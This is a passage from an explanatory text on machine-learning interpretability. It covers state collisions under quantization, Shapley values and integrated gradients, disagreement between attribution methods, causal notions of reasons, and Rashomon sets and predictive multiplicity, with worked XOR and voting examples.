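Von Strauss makes this precise with the separation margin, m, the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a given set. If every state moves by less than m/2, all the states remain distinct. No larger limit would guarantee this, because the two closest states could then move to the same point.

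Engineers often introduce such errors deliberately through quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. If we round each of the d numbers in a state to the nearest multiple of a step δ, each number moves by at most δ/2, so the whole state moves by at most √d·δ/2. Rounding is therefore safe if δ is less than m/√d. The XOR network has three distinct hidden states, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), with a margin of 1, so any step below 1/√2, about 0.71, is safe. Some larger steps are also safe, since rounding to whole numbers leaves all three states unchanged. Rounding to multiples of 3, however, turns both (0, 0) and (1, 0) into (0, 0).

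Von Strauss tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen models with 100,000 film reviews and web texts. He found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. For a state of 4,096 numbers, √d is 64, so the step must be less than 1/64 of the margin. This condition roughly held in every layer at 8 bits and failed in the deeper layers at 4 bits. The check is approximate because he estimated the margin from the closest 1% of prompts rather than the single closest pair.

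The 4-bit result also depends on a crude method of rounding. Von Strauss set each layer's rounding step from the largest number in any of that layer's states, so one unusually large number made the rounding coarse for all the others. He notes that choosing the scale more carefully could reduce the distortion. Even at 4 bits, a state of 4,096 numbers has far more possible values than are needed to separate 100,000 prompts.

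Nikolaou and colleagues had also tested 4-bit models and found no collisions, but they rounded the weights, not the states. Rounding the weights produces a different network, which can still compute finely graded states, and two prompts collide only if all 4,096 numbers in their states happen to match. Rounding the states merges any two that have the same nearest grid point. Weight rounding can cause collisions in principle, as in the adjustable XOR unit, where weights of 0.9 and 1.1 separate (1, 0) from (0, 1) and rounding both weights to 1 merges them. In a large network, such a merger would have to happen in thousands of numbers at once.

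Even without deliberate rounding, certain pairs of different prompts have last-token states that become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, according to *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024). Eventually the gap is too small for the computer's number format to represent. Experiments on Gemma 7B showed the effect.

Averaging helps explain how this can happen. A thousand ones average 1, while 999 ones and a zero average 0.999. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 0.999 rounds to 1. This is less of a problem for ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances between states in GPT-2 Small grew with prompt length at first and then levelled off. However, Von Strauss found that changing one token tends to move the state less in longer prompts.

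### A limit from counting

Even if a model used its states as efficiently as possible, some long prompts would have to produce the same state. At 16 bits per number, the last-token state of Llama 3.1 8B holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token carries up to log₂(128,256) ≈ 16.97 bits. At any length above 65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states, so at least two prompts must share a state. The model accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens, which can carry about 33 times as many bits as the state can hold.

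This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns real numbers. A real number has unlimited digits, so a single one could store any prompt, for example by listing each token's code number after the decimal point. The theorem guarantees that two states differ but sets no minimum distance between them, and a computer rounds away differences that are too small. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that transformers in practice operate on a finite number of bits. Storing the states at 32 bits would only double the limit.

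As with images, nearly all the inputs counted here are gibberish. Ordinary text is more predictable, so each token carries less information. If each token carried 4 bits, for instance, ordinary texts would not have to collide until they were about 16,000 tokens long. Much shorter texts could still collide, since a model may not use every possible state.

Two prompts with the same last-token state have the same next-token probabilities, so the extension by Hu and colleagues has the same limit. The rest of the answers may still differ, because the model also uses the states at earlier positions to predict later tokens. SIPIT uses those earlier states too, so the counting limit does not apply to it. Each extra token adds 65,536 bits to the record but only about 17 bits to the prompt.

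### Information that is present but unused

Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a sound basis for studying what happens inside a model. They argue that the last-token state still contains a fact about the prompt even when someone fails to read it from there. This holds for the idealised model, and probably for most short prompts in real ones. But if the state identifies the whole prompt, it contains every fact about the prompt, including those that have no effect on the answer, so finding a fact there is no evidence that the model used it. Badger points out that predicting the next token normally requires only a handful of the earlier ones.

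Adding one hidden unit to the XOR network shows that a hidden state can contain information the output doesn't use. The new unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), has a weight of 0 in the output. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) then have the hidden states (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). All four are different, so the hidden state identifies the input, but h3 has no effect on the output.

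If we change that weight from 0 to 0.001, the outputs become 0, 1, 1.001 and 0.001, so now even the output identifies the input. But rounded to the nearest whole number, the answers are the same as before. Someone who sees 1.001 can work out that x1 was 1 and x2 was 0, but the rounded answer would also have been 1 if x1 had been 0 and x2 had been 1.

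## Which inputs produced a decision, and why do attribution methods disagree?

A hidden state can contain facts that have no effect on the answer, and so can the input. For example, a loan application lists many details, some of which may not affect the model's decision. So even when we have the whole input, we may want to know which parts of it mattered. An attribution method scores each input feature for its contribution to one output. Different methods often give different scores for the same decision, largely because a feature's contribution depends on the alternative with which we compare the actual input, and the model doesn't determine which alternative to use.

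### Two ways to share out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the input features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. We start with no features, add them one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change in v when it joins. The Shapley value of feature i is its average credit over all orders:

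φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For any given v, this is the only method that satisfies four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
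- **Symmetry:** two features with the same effect on v get the same score.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The uniqueness is of limited help because a network accepts only complete inputs, so someone has to define v(S) when features are missing. The simplest definition fills in the missing features from a fixed reference input, called the baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley.

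Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a different method, integrated gradients. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. The gradient at the input can miss a contribution entirely. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0, even though moving from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

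IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

Integrated gradients satisfies the same four axioms, with the model's function f in place of v. It also satisfies implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Baseline Shapley satisfies implementation invariance too, but some other Shapley variants do not. Sundararajan and Najmi describe one that works through a network layer by layer. For the product of three inputs x1, x2 and x3, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros, it gives scores of ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it computes x1·(x2·x3).

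### Choosing the baseline

The XOR network outputs 1 at the input (1, 0) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the rise to explain is 1. The feature x2 is 0 in both inputs, so x1 gets all the credit. The Shapley value of x1 is 1 because x1 raises the output by 1 whether it is added before or after x2. For integrated gradients, the slope is 1 all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Multiplying it by the change in x1, which is also 1, gives x1 a score of 1, while x2 scores 0 because it doesn't change.

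With the baseline (1, 1), the output again rises from 0 to 1, but now x1 stays the same, so x2 gets all the credit. Its value falls from 1 to 0 while the slope is −1, so its score is (−1) × (−1) = 1.

These scores don't contradict each other, because each explains the output relative to a different baseline. Compared with (0, 0), the output is 1 instead of 0 because x1 is 1, and compared with (1, 1), it is 1 instead of 0 because x2 is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline with an output near zero, but both baselines meet that criterion.

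Averaging over several baselines still requires choosing which baselines to include. If we use all four binary inputs with equal weight, each feature's Shapley value is ¼. The values add up to ½, the gap between this output and the average output. They reasonably explain why the output is above average, but averaging over a different set of inputs could give different scores.

Both methods give zero to any feature whose value equals the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels can't receive credit, even if the object in the photograph is black. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this property deliberately. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline that keeps the applicant's age and other fixed characteristics would limit the explanation to things the applicant can change.

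### Choosing a path

Fixing the baseline still leaves some freedom. At the input (1, 0.5), the XOR network's output is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores depend on the route we take from one input to the other:

| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change x1, then x2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Change x2, then x1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of these two routes (Shapley) | 0.5 | 0 |
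| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Every row adds up to 0.5, as completeness requires. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, state the theorem that any method satisfying completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. Infinitely many methods therefore qualify. If we also require symmetry, the straight line is the only single path that qualifies, but averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also qualify.

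Sundararajan and Najmi show which axioms single out each method. Both of their uniqueness results assume linearity, dummy, symmetry and indifference to units (switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit shouldn't change a score), along with minor technical conditions. Adding proportionality singles out integrated gradients. This axiom requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The XOR network depends only on x1 + x2, which is why the straight line splits the credit two to one. Adding demand monotonicity instead singles out Baseline Shapley. This axiom requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, that feature's score never falls as its value rises.

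Neither axiom seems compelling enough to rule out the other method. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, the number that limits the result, while the Shapley value gives half to each number. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

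In a linear model, each feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, whichever path is used. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this exact agreement between paths to check that its software works.

### Removing a feature

SHAP, a widely used family of tools for estimating Shapley values, usually replaces missing features with values from a sample of data instead of a single baseline. It can do this in two ways. Interventional removal keeps the features in S at their actual values and draws the rest from the data, even if the combination is implausible. Conditional removal draws the rest only from cases that match the actual input on S.

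Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that ignores one of its inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1. Suppose x1 and x2 are binary, always equal, and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½. Interventional removal attributes the whole difference of ½ to x1. Conditional removal attributes ¼ to each feature, because x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1.

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional removal. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers fed into the program. The characteristics may be related in complicated ways, but only the numbers cause the program's output, and replacing the number x2 does not change that output.

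Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional removal could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a forbidden feature. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model ignored seven of them, but conditional removal still gave those seven nonzero scores. Sparse data can also distort the scores. If no other patient shares any of a person's exact values, each feature alone identifies that person. The first feature added then gets all the credit in every order, so all the features end up with equal scores, however the model uses them.

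Interventional removal seems the better choice for tracing one decision through a given model, because it gives no credit to features the model ignores. The main objection is that it mixes values from different cases and may produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, such as a four-year-old with a mortgage. The output for such an input may be a poor guide to how the model treats real people. Conditional removal is more useful for learning what each fact about a person reveals about the likely output. The two methods give the same result if the features are statistically independent, but features in data about people rarely are.

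We also have to choose which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a simple credit model has at least three: the log-odds, the probability and the final yes or no. Suppose an applicant's score is x1 + x2, the bank approves any score of at least 1, and the applicant has x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values for the score are 3 and 1. For the decision they are ½ and ½, because either feature alone would have been enough for approval.

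### What a score can't reveal

A feature can have a positive score even when raising it would lower the output, and a zero score even when the output depends on it. People often assume otherwise. In the table of routes above, integrated gradients gives both features positive scores at (1, 0.5), but a small increase in either one lowers the output. The Shapley value of x2 is zero, but the output depends on x2 as much as on x1.

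Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorems cover every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which can be one input or a distribution. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

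The question is how the model behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its actual value xⱼ. There are two assumptions:

1. The feature can take every value in some open interval that contains the whole range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. The baseline gives positive probability to values that are inside this interval but outside that range.
2. Take any behaviour g, a rule for how the output depends on feature j within the range. The class of possible models contains every function that follows g there and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, everywhere else. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this when g is itself piecewise linear.

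Under these assumptions, for any behaviour g and any number φ, the class contains a model that behaves exactly like g near the input and for which every complete and linear method gives that feature the score φ. The feature can therefore have the same score whether the output rises, falls or stays flat.

The proof uses a model that depends on only one feature, so completeness requires that feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. We can give that average any value by changing f away from x while leaving it unchanged near x. For example, suppose x = 1 and the baseline is 0. The function f(x) = x has a score of 1 and is rising at x = 1. A function that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls through 1 at x = 1, also has a score of 1.

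Suppose a user sees only the score and wants to test whether a model is rising or falling. The test's sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the behaviour it looks for, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over all models in the class, specificity can't exceed 1 − sensitivity, so the test does no better than a coin flip.

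This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on real models than on the ones in the proof, but there is some evidence that the problem is common. Under the conditions Bilodeau and colleagues set, the sign of the score was wrong more than a quarter of the time for functions of the form axⁿ − x with a randomly drawn a, even though these functions are too simple for the theorem to apply. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

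Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. LIME alters the input many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

Anyone who can run the model can answer their question more directly by changing the feature and seeing what happens, though even a simple question can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The check never raises a false alarm and catches over 90% of real effects, provided the output can't change faster than the input.

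*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The argument depends on there being several equally accurate models. If one model relies mostly on income and another mostly on a correlated feature such as rent, no single ranking of income and rent can be right for both models.

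### How much the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared.

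The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP scored regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) scored pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

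On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We should expect this if the choice of question matters most, since the gradient and SmoothGrad measure the effect of small changes, while the other two methods measure contributions relative to a baseline.

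More recent studies find similar disagreement. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features. Their rankings of those eight were only weakly correlated (Kendall's τ = 0.43), and the correlation is not statistically significant for so few features. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The study also warns against averaging the two rankings, because the result depends on how the scores are rescaled and does not represent a consensus.

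Changing the settings of a single attribution method can also produce conflicting explanations. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds floods in radar images. They replaced patches of the image and measured how the predictions changed. Different patch shapes and replacement values sometimes led to contradictory maps of the important regions. Brightness in a radar image has a physical meaning, so filling a patch with uniform grey isn't a neutral way to remove its content.

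An attribution method can give different results even when it is run twice with the same settings. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same loan applicant, whom the model had refused with high confidence. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the other.

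The scores vary between runs because the tools rely on sampling. With n features, an exact calculation for one feature must consider all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of the other features and average over the whole data set for each set. The tools use samples instead. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background examples, a size common in SHAP's tutorials. Summarising the data into clusters made the runs more consistent, but could move the scores away from those based on the full data.

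### Is disagreement a defect?

One reply to these findings is that the methods measure different things, so they should disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a way of removing features, a baseline, a path and a way of altering the input. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. They propose that anyone who publishes attribution scores should also publish the choices behind them.

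The reply works well for the XOR network, where each baseline gives a correct answer to a clear question. It probably also explains much of what Krishna and colleagues measured. But it doesn't justify the difference between the refused applicant's two lists, because the user asked for the same thing both times. Each sample of background data does define a slightly different question, but the user has no reason to care which 100 randomly chosen people the applicant is compared with.

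Attribution scores can also be a poor guide to which features users can safely ignore. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) changed features in two data sets and compared the effects with the features' SHAP and LIME scores. Between 26% and 33% of the features with near-zero scores still affected the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed tolerance. They caution that this doesn't prove the scores wrong, since a feature can matter only in combination with others. But a user who ignored every feature with a near-zero score would have ignored some that had an effect.

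A more practical worry is that people don't know what an attribution score measures. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements between methods, 86% of the answers described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said the practitioner had no way to resolve them. According to *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), disagreement can be a useful source of diversity when everyone is cooperating, but when interests conflict, it lets the person giving the explanation pick the most convenient one.

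### Reasons as sets of inputs

We can also explain a decision with sets of features instead of scores. For the input (1, 0) to the XOR network, neither x1 = 1 nor x2 = 0 guarantees the output by itself, and a list of two scores doesn't make this clear.

A set of features is a sufficient reason if keeping those features at their actual values guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. A set is a flipping set if changing only those features can change the decision. Either kind of set is minimal if it contains no smaller set of the same kind. Both definitions depend on which values the features can take, and here we allow only 0 and 1.

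At (1, 0), the XOR network has one minimal sufficient reason, which contains both features, and two minimal flipping sets, x1 alone and x2 alone. For the function "x1 or x2" at (1, 1), each feature is a sufficient reason by itself, and flipping the output requires changing both.

A flipping set must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason. If it missed one, the features in that sufficient reason would keep their values and guarantee the original decision.

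A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have flipped the decision, for example "you would have got the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". There are usually many such changes. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applies ten algorithms for finding them to one applicant from an Australian credit data set, and the suggested changes vary widely. Several of these explanations can be correct at once, so a lender that owes an applicant a reason may choose the least embarrassing of the correct ones.

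### When no single input makes a difference

Suppose nine people vote on a motion that needs five votes to pass, and all nine vote in favour. A network with two hidden units can compute the result as ReLU(s − 4) − ReLU(s − 5), where s is the number of votes in favour. The output is 1 when the motion passes and 0 when it fails.

Any five votes guarantee that the motion passes, and four don't, so the minimal sufficient reasons are the sets of five votes. There are 9! / (5! × 4!) = 126 of them. To defeat the motion, at least five people must change their votes, leaving four in favour. The minimal flipping sets are therefore the same 126 sets. Each vote belongs to 70 of them. With 99 voters instead of nine, there would be about 5 × 10²⁸ sets of each kind, far too many to list.

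If a motion passes nine to zero, changing any one vote still leaves it passing eight to one. A method that alters one feature at a time gives every vote a score of zero, even though the votes decided the result. The gradient is also zero. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that the outcome has more causes than necessary, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. It can also happen inside a network when two components do the same job.

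Shapley values work better because they also account for smaller groups of voters. With a baseline of nine votes against, a vote gets credit when it is the fifth to switch to being in favor. This happens in one ninth of the possible orders, so each vote scores 1/9. Integrated gradients gives the same result.

Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause, a vote is roughly a cause if the result would depend on it after some change to the other votes, as long as that change alone wouldn't have altered the result. Take any one vote, and suppose four of the other eight voters had voted against. The motion would still have passed, by five to four, but changing that one vote would then defeat it. Each of the nine votes is therefore a cause.

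Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which we may hold other votes fixed only at their actual values. Under this version no single vote is a cause, but each set of five votes is, so each vote is part of a cause. Hana Chockler and Halpern also defined a vote's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before the given vote becomes decisive. Here k is 4, so each voter's responsibility is 1/5.

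The answers change if the motion passes by only five votes to four:

| Question about one vote in favour | Result 9–0 | Result 5–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Would changing it alone defeat the motion? | No | Yes |
| What is its Shapley value, with all votes against as the baseline? | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| Is it a cause in Halpern and Pearl's original sense? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a cause in Halpern's later sense? | Only as part of a set of five | Yes |
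| What is its degree of responsibility? | 1/5 | 1 |

In a 5–4 vote, the five votes in favour form the only minimal sufficient reason, and each of them is a minimal flipping set by itself. In a 9–0 vote, all nine votes are interchangeable, so any rule that picks one vote, or one set of five, as the reason for the result must use something other than the votes and the voting rule.

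## Do equally accurate models decide for the same reasons?

Equally accurate models often decide for different reasons, and sometimes they make different decisions. A bank may train two models on the same records and find that both judge 90% of past loans correctly but refuse different people, or refuse the same person because of different features. An attribution score describes only one of these models. How well it applies to the other depends on how similar the two models are.

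### The set of good models

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named the existence of many different models with about the same error the "Rashomon effect", after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same crime. His simplest example is a linear equation that may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. In the three equations he gives as an illustration, only one variable appears in more than one equation, so which variables seem important depends on which equation we choose.

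Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this observation into a definition. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the average error of model f, f_ref is a reference model (usually the best one available) and ε is the tolerance. If the reference model is wrong in 10% of cases and ε is 0.02, the set contains every model in the class with an error of at most 12%. Other researchers use a relative tolerance and multiply the reference error by 1 + ε. With the same ε, the set then contains only models with an error of at most 10.2%.

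The value of ε has to be chosen, not derived mathematically, and according to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), the right choice depends on the application. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that the amount of disagreement among good models varied considerably with the performance measure used to define "good".

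The members of a Rashomon set are different functions. Swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network changes the list of weights but not the function, so the swapped network is not a new member of the set. Researchers call a problem underspecified when several functions reach the required accuracy on the data.

For some kinds of model, a computer can list the whole set of about equally accurate models. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) produced the first complete lists for small trees in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. Their program builds trees piece by piece. For each partial tree, it adds the errors in the finished leaves to a small penalty for every leaf, counting no errors for the unfinished leaves. If the total exceeds the limit,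 every completed version of that tree would exceed it too, so the program discards them all at once.

The sets can still be enormous. Xin and colleagues found 10¹² trees within 15% of the best on COMPAS, a collection of American criminal records named after a commercial risk score. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees in order of quality, so a user who stops early still has the best ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that is orders of magnitude faster but doesn't guarantee a complete set. It quickly estimates how well each partial tree could turn out, and it regularly recovers almost the full set.

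Nobody can list the Rashomon set of a large neural network, so researchers train the network many times and keep the runs that score well. This finds only some of the good models, so it can show that some good models conflict but not that all of them agree.

### Two networks that compute XOR

The four binary inputs leave the XOR problem underspecified. The original XOR network's output depends only on the sum of the inputs, while the alternative network, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), outputs the absolute difference between them. Neither network makes errors on these four inputs, so both belong to the Rashomon set even when the tolerance is zero.

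| Input (x1, x2) | Network that counts | Network that compares |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

For inputs between 0 and 1, the two networks agree whenever at least one input is exactly 0 or 1. A tester who starts from a binary input and changes one feature at a time within that range will therefore never see a difference. Shapley values don't reveal it either if both the input and the baseline are binary. They then use only the outputs at binary inputs, so the two networks get identical attribution scores even though they work differently.

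### Different answers for the same person

Predictive multiplicity means that models in the Rashomon set give different predictions for the same case. Suppose two classifiers each sort the same 100 people into two groups and get 90 right. They agree on everyone if they make the same ten errors, but disagree on 20 people if their errors don't overlap. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that for any model that makes errors, there can be another that makes the same number of errors about different people.

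With more models, every person can get conflicting answers. Suppose ten classifiers judge the same 100 people, and each is wrong about a different ten. Any two classifiers disagree on only 20 people, but every person gets a wrong answer from one classifier and a right answer from the other nine. Researchers call the share of people who get conflicting answers from models in the set "ambiguity". "Discrepancy" is the largest share of answers that could change if we replaced the reference model with one other good model.

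*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% among linear classifiers that predict rearrest from the COMPAS data and are within one percentage point of the lowest error. Ambiguity may also affect some groups more than others. For models that estimate the risk of rearrest, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

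*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a newer study, found much less conflict. It used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build 78 scoring systems, which add up points for facts about a prisoner. The models had similar error rates but weighted those facts very differently. For people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction 91% of the time on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

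Singh and Castillo also calculated how much the models could have disagreed. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, and the total is largest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. For 78 models that are each wrong a third of the time, which is roughly the error rate here, the average pair could disagree on up to about 45% of people. The actual figure was 9%, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. They disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold. One possible reason for the low disagreement is that other requirements, such as never raising a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation, left fewer models to choose from.

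### The same answer from different features

*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes explanation multiplicity, in which several explanations of the same case are equally plausible. This can occur even when all the models give the same answer.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) examined this question with models that predicted what a car would do next in a driving scene. SHAP ranked the features behind each prediction, and the study scored agreement between the models' rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Agreement averaged 0.32 for 100 models made of decision trees and 0.07 for 32 graph neural networks, which represent a scene as objects and the relations between them. For correct predictions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.14. Random rankings by 32 models would average about 0.03, so the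 networks' rankings had very little in common. But these scores cover more than 40 features, many of which probably matter little, and the tree models agreed better on the few most important ones.

In later work on testing explanations, Spieker and colleagues found little explanation multiplicity on simpler data, using 16 good models of Californian house prices and 27 good models of wine quality. SHAP gave two models different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons, and LIME did so in 3% or fewer. When SHAP's top features differed, the researchers checked whether each model was more sensitive than the other to its own top feature. In 66% to 76% of these cases, this was not true. Many of the apparent differences between models may therefore have come from SHAP.

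Hwang and colleagues separated the effect of retraining from that of SHAP's random sampling. They retrained the model with SHAP's random seed fixed, then varied the seed with the model fixed. On two small data sets, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On two larger ones, SHAP's sampling did. Without this check, comparing explanations across models can't show how much of the difference is due to the models.

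### How much comes from chance

Training a neural network involves random choices, and these alone can produce very different models. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He also found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error.

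Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separately varied three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each source and another 100 with all three varying, then repeated this with different settings on five data sets. Ambiguity, the share of images on which at least one good network differs from the rest, reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 86% accurate. It was usually below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images on which accuracy was about 93%. Because a single differing network makes an image ambiguous, these figures are a poor guide to how often two networks disagree.

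On the three data sets without photographs, varying the random starting weights usually produced the fewest networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed most. Apicella and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that gave the same answer. Pairs with different starting weights generally shared the fewest important features. The number of good models therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much they differ. On images, the source of randomness made less difference.

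The training data also depend on chance. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that the same procedure would have produced a different model if the random part of data collection had turned out differently. These models are equally legitimate because they come from the same process, even if their measured accuracy differs.

### Explaining a model and learning about the world

The statement "this model refused the application because of the applicant's rent" is about one model, so it can be true even if a thousand equally accurate models ignore rent. But even one such model is a good reason to doubt that the first model supports a claim about the world, such as "high rent leads people to default." Multiplicity is therefore a much bigger problem for scientific conclusions than for explanations of a particular model, although an explanation may stop being true when the developer retrains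 the model.

Fisher and colleagues suggest reporting how much every good model relies on a feature, rather than how much one model does. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling that feature's values and dividing the model's resulting error by its normal error. A value of 1 means scrambling doesn't change the error.

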